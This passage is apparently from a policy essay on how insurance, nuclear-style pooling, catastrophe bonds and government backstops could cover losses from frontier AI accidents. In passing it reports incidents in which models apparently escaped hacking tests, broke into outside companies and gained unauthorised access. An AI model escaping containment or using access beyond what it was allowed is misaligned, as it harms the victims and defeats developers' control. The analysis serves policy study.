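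Before selling this kind of cover, insurers often run simulations to estimate how often a model will make errors. This is better than a questionnaire and somewhat supports Trout's view, but the policies are tiny compared with what a frontier developer might owe. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

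Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. But when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in these filings, so Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence. Its insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

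Past payouts don't explain why insurers are retreating. The insurer Allianz says AI wouldn't yet rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses, though it thinks companies record many AI losses under other headings, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026).

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which went from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but growth alone wouldn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that cyber insurance became a large business without making its customers much safer.

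### One failure and thousands of claims

Insurers could probably survive an expensive AI accident at a single company. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million. They are more afraid that a fault in one widely used model will harm thousands of their customers at once.

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of losing the full amount this year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different cities, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million.

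Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that this model fails. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other it owes $10 billion. It needs access to about $10 billion every year to be sure of paying. If investors charge 5% a year to provide that money, the insurer has to find another $500 million:

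| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money needed in reserve for a bad year | About $30 million | About $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of that reserve per policy | $150 | $50,000 |
| Premium that covers both | $10,150 | $60,000 |

Insurers usually deal with this problem by selling to customers in different places and industries. That doesn't help much if a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Spain use the same model. An insurer could limit how many users of each model it covers, but a few developers supply most of the market.

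Internal evaluations can create the same problem through a shared contractor. Irregular ran hacking exercises for Anthropic, Meta and reportedly Google. If one insurer had covered all three, a single mistake by Irregular could have brought claims under every policy, even though the insurer might have treated them as separate risks. The mutual that Trout proposes would have this problem too, because it would insure several developers together.

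A shared risk also gives the insurer a stronger reason to inspect. Checking Irregular's test environment once could prevent losses on all three policies. Trout similarly argues that a fire insurer covering a whole street benefits when one house becomes less likely to burn.

### Who would pay after a test goes wrong

The victim's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the Hugging Face attack to consider how existing policies would respond. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the customer's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. It may pay for investigation, data recovery and lost income. Many policies exclude government-sponsored attacks, but few yet exclude attacks by AI.

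The victim's insurer can usually then sue the developer to recover what it paid, so the insurer takes over much of the work of proving negligence. A victim without cyber insurance has to prove negligence itself. A victim's customers may also need their own insurance for income they lose because their supplier was attacked.

The developer's insurance is less certain to respond:

| Developer's policy | Might it pay for harm to an outside company? | Main difficulty |
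|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Probably not | It may not cover attacks on others unless there was a "system failure" as the policy defines it |
| Errors and omissions (professional mistakes) | Possibly | Someone must allege that the developer acted wrongly |
| General liability | Possibly, for injury or property damage | Purely financial losses may fall outside it, and an AI exclusion may apply |
| Directors' and officers' | No, but it may cover related claims against executives | Exclusions for misconduct |

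Form CG 40 47 could remove general liability cover for an evaluation that caused physical harm. The form for products and completed work matters less, because a developer that is still testing a model hasn't sold it to anyone.

Stewarts doubts that a claimant could trigger errors and omissions cover just by showing that an agent had "gone rogue". The claimant would also have to show that the developer hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. If a legislature adopted strict liability, a careful developer might therefore have to compensate the victim while its insurer argued that the policy didn't apply because nobody had done anything wrong.

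Insurers also commonly exclude harm that the customer intended. Stewarts argues that an agent's attack shouldn't count as intended, because intent is a human state of mind and nobody at the company wanted the attack. That argument would be harder to make if the law treated the model's acts as the company's own, as some reformers propose. Hugging Face might then win more easily in court, but OpenAI's insurer would have a new reason not to pay. A legislature that adopted such a rule should state that it doesn't release insurers from paying.

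Some policies exclude injuries that the customer "expected" or intended. OpenAI's insurer might argue that, after the warning signs in May, the company should have expected another escape. But carelessness is different from expecting harm, and according to National Law Review, the ordinary rules for interpreting policies favour the customer.

The number of events can affect a payout as much as the wording of an exclusion. Suppose a model breaks into 20 companies and each loses $800,000, or $16 million in total. Under the developer's policy, the developer pays the first $1 million of losses from each event, and the insurer pays up to $10 million of the rest. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as 20 events, it pays nothing, because each loss is below $1 million.

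Insurance for directors could also affect what employees report. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover executives because of a safety problem that staff reported internally under September's voluntary accord. Executives might respond by fixing problems quickly or by preventing staff from recording them.

### What would settle the argument

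The clearest evidence for Trout's view would be two developers of similar size paying different premiums because one isolates its tests better, with a gap large enough to affect their decisions. In the earlier example with $20 billion of cover, a discount of just over $15 million was enough to make the developer choose the better safety measures. Insurers rarely publish what individual customers pay, so a regulator would probably have to collect the figures. Anthropic's filing reports that its directors' insurance is becoming more expensive, but a company preparing to sell shares would expect that whatever its safety record.

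An insurer could also prove Schwarcz and Wolff partly wrong without changing its prices, for example by refusing to renew a policy until the developer installed a monitor, or by finding an open internet connection before the developer did. One well-documented case of this kind would be better evidence that insurance improves safety than another billion dollars in premiums.

Corporate policies usually last a year, so most developers should have renewed theirs by late 2027. If insurers ask the same questions as before and raise everyone's premium in line with revenue, AI insurance will look very much like the cyber insurance that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

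Researchers will find it harder to establish whether insurance reduces accidents. There are only about five frontier developers, so one bad year at one company could change any comparison. Policies for businesses that use AI agents will provide better data, because there could be thousands of customers. Researchers could compare the same businesses before and after an insurer starts testing their systems, so that they don't credit the insurer for low accident rates among customers who were already careful.

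Whether developers publish their findings after an accident will also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents in 2026, and other developers could learn from them. If developers buy much larger policies and their insurers' lawyers then persuade them to stop publishing, the insurance is probably reducing lawsuits more than harm.

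## Who pays for losses larger than a developer and its insurers can cover?

An AI accident could cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Victims would bear the rest, unless Congress voted to help them afterwards. Other industries have arrangements for losses this large, and proposals for AI draw on them.

### Why nobody prices the largest losses

An insurer can also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay everything it owes. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion in capital sells a developer $50 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will owe the full amount. The expected claim is $50 million a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It can profit on average from any premium above that.

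Such a premium would do little to make the developer safer. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public $25 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount larger than that. If the precaution cost $10 million, the discount wouldn't cover it.

Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital for the policies they sell. Insurers therefore limit each policy to what they can afford to pay, and the premium doesn't reflect damage above that limit. They can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. But according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an AI catastrophe could exceed any one insurer's capital and strain the reinsurers as well.

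### How American nuclear operators share a loss

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. It limits what the industry has to pay after an accident and arranges for the money to be available. In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

The first layer is ordinary insurance. Every nuclear plant site must have as much liability cover as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A single pool of insurers provides it, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

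If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, no matter whose reactor failed. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can raise it to $165.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge and the private insurance, about $16.3 billion is available for one accident.

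The industry's liability stops there. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any further damage, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Here is how the layers would apply to two invented accidents, each at a single reactor:

| | $9 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums from all operators | $8.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
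| Left for Congress to consider | Nothing | $23.7 billion |
| Payment per reactor | $89.5 million | $165.9 million |

Victims might have to wait for their money, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. At that rate, the last payment would arrive in the fourth year after the smaller accident and the seventh year after the larger one. Once payouts pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must also approve a plan for which claims are paid first.

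In return for the cap, operators accept all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. No accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. Negligence law would probably not compensate a clinic that lost only referrals, but a similar AI scheme could if the statute covered that kind of loss.

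The weakness of the second layer is that a careless operator pays no more than a careful one. In the $9 billion accident, the careless operator would contribute $89.5 million, about 1% of the damage, the same amount as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. The careless operator still has other reasons to be careful, since it would lose an expensive reactor and the regulator can shut it down.

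The shared payments also give operators a reason to monitor each other's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. They also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power, so the payments were not their only reason.

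### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Raising $15.8 billion from five frontier developers would require charging each about $3.2 billion. One benefit would be that a careless developer would pay a fifth of the shared loss instead of about 1%, and its rivals would each have far more reason to worry about its safety.

A pool this small is also fragile. If the accident bankrupts one member, the pool loses a fifth of its money. The other members may be in financial trouble at the same time, because customers might stop trusting AI or the government might suspend similar models. Alphabet and Meta have other businesses to draw on, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little besides AI.

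An AI law would also need to keep developers in the pool after they stop training frontier models. Otherwise, a developer could stop training and avoid paying for harm from models it had already released. The nuclear pool has a similar rule, and its 95 reactors include one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates.

Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from contributing to the second layer and limits their total liability to $560 million. Size is a reasonable guide to how much damage a reactor can do, but a poor guide to how much damage an AI developer can cause.

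The private layer would also cost more for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear operators pay premiums of about 0.3% of their cover each year. Trout expects 6–10% for AI, so $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million a year.

One advantage of a pool is that it could compensate victims of an AI attack who cannot tell whose model was responsible. Reactor accidents don't pose this problem because their location is known. If all members paid equally, victims would only need to show that some member's model caused the damage. But the members would presumably refuse to pay for damage caused by a free model from a developer outside the pool.

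### When rivals pay for a failed developer

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the responsible developer pay first and its rivals pay only what it can't. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed.

Each rival's share would depend on the risk it posed. A formula might use the company's computing use, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, already uses formulas to set each bank's contribution.

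Suppose a developer worth $10 billion causes the $40 billion loss. It pays everything it has and fails. If the formula assigns its four rivals 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining $30 billion, they owe $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion. Victims get the full $40 billion as long as all four rivals can pay. If the rival that owes $3 billion has only $1 billion, it fails too, and someone else has to cover the other $2 billion.

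Friedman hopes this threat would make developers monitor each other, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling their models. Developers now gain little from giving such tools to competitors, but under his scheme a developer would save money whenever a tool it shared prevented a competitor's accident. Developers might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and offer better cover to members that take extra precautions.

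The incentive would be modest if the catastrophe were unlikely. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident each year, the largest rival's expected cost would be $12 million a year and the smallest's $3 million. That would pay for a few inspectors, but the smaller rivals might leave the inspecting to the largest. OpenAI also seems unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers examine an unreleased model, so an independent inspector paid by all the members would be more realistic.

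Careful developers have good reason to object to paying for a disaster they did nothing to cause. Friedman's suggested formula might not reward their care, because it uses computing, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. A large company that isolated its hacking tests could owe more than a smaller, careless rival. The formula should also include inspection results, even though these are harder to quantify.

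Friedman argues that moral hazard is small if the responsible developer must exhaust its own money before its rivals pay. But he would sometimes keep that developer in business, for example when it was close to a major safety breakthrough or when its failure might put its technology in worse hands. The law could then make rivals pay once a judgment passed a fixed amount, and treat their payments as a loan. This exception would be dangerous because almost any frontier developer could claim to be indispensable.

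He also thinks some remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers that expect their rivals to take more risks would watch them more closely. This requires developers to have some power to stop the risky behavior they see. Otherwise, a developer that learned a competitor was careless could complain but might still have to pay.

Companies could use cooperation on safety as a cover for collusion. Five companies help the public by agreeing on how to isolate a test, but not by agreeing to delay their best models until they can all raise prices, or to set safety rules that no newcomer can afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, and he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A narrower exemption would be better. It could cover containment methods and incident reports, with copies going to the government, but not prices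 or customers.

He acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts reject most victims' claims, rivals never have to pay and have no reason to monitor anyone.

### Bonds that lose their value after an AI disaster

A catastrophe bond transfers the loss to investors. They put up the money in advance, so victims don't have to worry about whether an insurer can pay. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks.

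Under the AI Frontiers proposal, a developer would set up a separate company to hold bond investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined event (the trigger) occurred during the bond's term, the money would go towards the developer's liabilities. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the term ended.

The proposal puts the investors' expected loss at 2% of their money each year. It adds a reward of four to six times that amount for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so the coupon comes to 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

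At first, the bonds would raise no more than the private insurance at one nuclear site. A $400 million bond would cover 1% of the $40 billion loss. At a 12% coupon, a developer's payments would add up to the bond's full value in a little over eight years, so a company as rich as Anthropic might find it cheaper to keep $400 million in the bank.

The better argument for the bonds is that they would put a public price on safety. Part of each coupon would depend on an index of how well the developer controlled its risks, based on independent evaluations. This would give investors a reason to study developers, and developers a reason to publish more about their safety. The proposal compares the index to a credit rating, but rating agencies were too lenient before 2008, so investors rather than developers should choose and pay whoever compiles the index.

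Choosing what triggers the bond's payout is harder. The bond could pay once a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could instead pay after a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power. That would be faster, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a disaster might happen without it. Developers would also often hold the only records of the event, and they can be slow to find it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

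A trigger could also depend on total AI losses across the industry. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to avoid its own accidents. The proposal describes a compromise in which money is set aside after a measurable event and a court later decides whether to release it. Victims would still have to wait for the court, but the money would be there if they won.

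Hurricanes rarely affect share prices much, whereas an AI disaster would probably damage technology shares at the same time as the bonds lost their value. Investors would therefore want a higher return, or would bet against technology companies to protect themselves. According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger.

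### A backstop like the one for terrorism

A government backstop is a promise to pay losses above what private parties can cover. The main American example outside nuclear power is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, and Congress feared that businesses couldn't borrow or build without it.

US insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the government pays part of the claims after a large attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the government pays only if the treasury secretary certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in losses, and insured terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the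 government reimburses 80% of the insurer's losses above that.

Neither the government nor the insurers pay for losses above $100 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *housing and insurance subcommittee examines the functions of the terrorism risk insurance*.

The deductible works because large commercial insurers collect so much in premiums. A specialised AI insurer wouldn't. Suppose a mutual insured all five frontier developers for $1 billion a year in total, which is what five $2 billion policies would cost at Trout's highest rate. Now suppose that, with a backstop behind it, it had agreed to cover the whole $40 billion loss. The first column shows a large insurer facing the same claim:

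| | Large commercial insurer | AI mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premiums that count | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Deductible | $4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Insurer's 20% of the rest | $7.2 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Government pays | $28.8 billion | $31.8 billion |

The mutual would owe an amount equal to more than eight years of premiums and might well fail. Because TRIA reimburses insurers for what they pay, an insurer's inability to pay would also disrupt the government's contribution. An AI backstop would need a fixed deductible in the billions and proof that the insurer could afford its share.

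The government would probably get its money back eventually. After a terrorist attack with insured losses below about $53 billion, on the figures for 2025, it must add a surcharge to commercial insurance policies to recover 140% of what it paid. In the AI example, that comes to almost $45 billion. If everyone with commercial insurance paid the surcharge, businesses such as restaurants and farms would be paying for a developer's accident. If only the five developers paid, they would owe nearly $9 billion each, and the backstop would amount to a government loan repaid through something like Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums.

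TRIA gives the government and insurers little reason to monitor the customers they cover. The government bears most of a large loss, but it charges insurers nothing beforehand, so it can't offer a discount for safer customers. Insurers have less reason to inspect their customers when the government will pay 80% of a claim above the deductible. For AI, Congress could charge for the cover in advance, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option for TRIA. Congress should also give the government a right to inspect AI developers.

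The existing terrorism insurance programme might pay for some AI-enabled attacks. The Treasury has included cyber-liability policies since 2016, so the programme could pay if a terrorist used a model to damage a power company. But the attack would have to meet the programme's other thresholds, and many policies may exclude chemical and biological attacks. The programme wouldn't cover a model's accidental escape from a hacking test, because that isn't terrorism.

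Temporary backstops also tend to last. Congress designed TRIA to run for three years, until private insurers could cover terrorism risk alone, and has extended it four times. Insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, and the government has never paid a claim. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate unanimously passed an extension in September. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reported that the bills differed, so the two houses still had to agree on a text.

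### Do caps and backstops subsidise danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, perhaps faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Still, the cap could leave large losses uncovered. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, cost the public more than $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

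A cap could be a far larger subsidy for AI. If an accident caused $200 billion in damage and liability were capped at $16 billion, a company that could otherwise have paid in full would save $184 billion. The cap's expected benefit to that company would be $18.4 million a year if the annual chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000, and $1.84 billion a year if it were 1 in 100. The cap helps the richest developers most. A developer with only $5 billion gains nothing from it, because it couldn't have paid $16 billion anyway.

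The usual argument for capping nuclear liability also applies poorly to frontier AI. Reactor builders wanted limits on their liability before they would invest, and the industry still considers them essential for new reactors. Frontier AI developers have raised and spent enormous sums without one.

A government backstop is easier to defend, because it can leave the developer fully liable and still make sure victims get paid. The government could pay them first and then recover what it could from the developer. It could also punish carelessness separately, as it does with contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The department covers their liability for accidents but can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for breaking those rules knowingly and wilfully.

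### Who has asked for a federal backstop

A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported in late 2026 that some industry officials had called for a government liability backstop. It didn't name the officials or describe a bill. The article was about insurance, so they could have been insurance executives, AI executives or both. An insurer would mainly want a limit on the claims it pays, while a developer might want a limit on its liability.

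Some of the industry's critics also want a backstop. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls on Congress to set up "financial backstops", along with licensing, safety evaluations and liability, before Anthropic or OpenAI sells shares to the public. The phrase may refer to money that developers would have to provide, which would be the opposite of a subsidy.

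Neither request had become law. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October and was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The article describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which would provide for independent evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. Its description of the bill doesn't mention a backstop.

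### Losses no payment can compensate

All of these schemes assume that someone survives to make a claim and that a court can order payment. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only when money can make up for the harm afterwards. For catastrophic or existential harm, it says, only regulation in advance works, including a legal power to stop the activity.

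The prospect of damages gives a developer no reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the legal system, because it would never have to pay them, however large its insurance policy. Retrospective premiums don't work either if nobody is left to collect them. Catastrophe bonds also fail, even though investors put up the money in advance. Investors who expect to lose everything else in the disaster won't demand a higher coupon for the risk of losing the bond too.

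The argument doesn't apply to every catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States trillions of dollars, but the country's courts and Congress kept working and could compensate people. Making developers pay for survivable accidents may also prevent some that people would not survive, because isolating a model to keep it out of a hospital's network could also keep it out of more dangerous places.

Government could also charge developers a yearly fee based on the estimated risk of the worst disasters. Developers would pay it before a disaster, while the courts still worked, but the fee would depend on the same uncertain estimates as Weil's punitive damages for near misses. It also can't stop a developer that expects a dangerous model to earn more than the fee.

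Only a power to forbid the model can do that. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, a federal judge could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A 1% chance of disaster sometime in the next year would be an enormous risk to take with other people's lives, but it might not count as "imminent".
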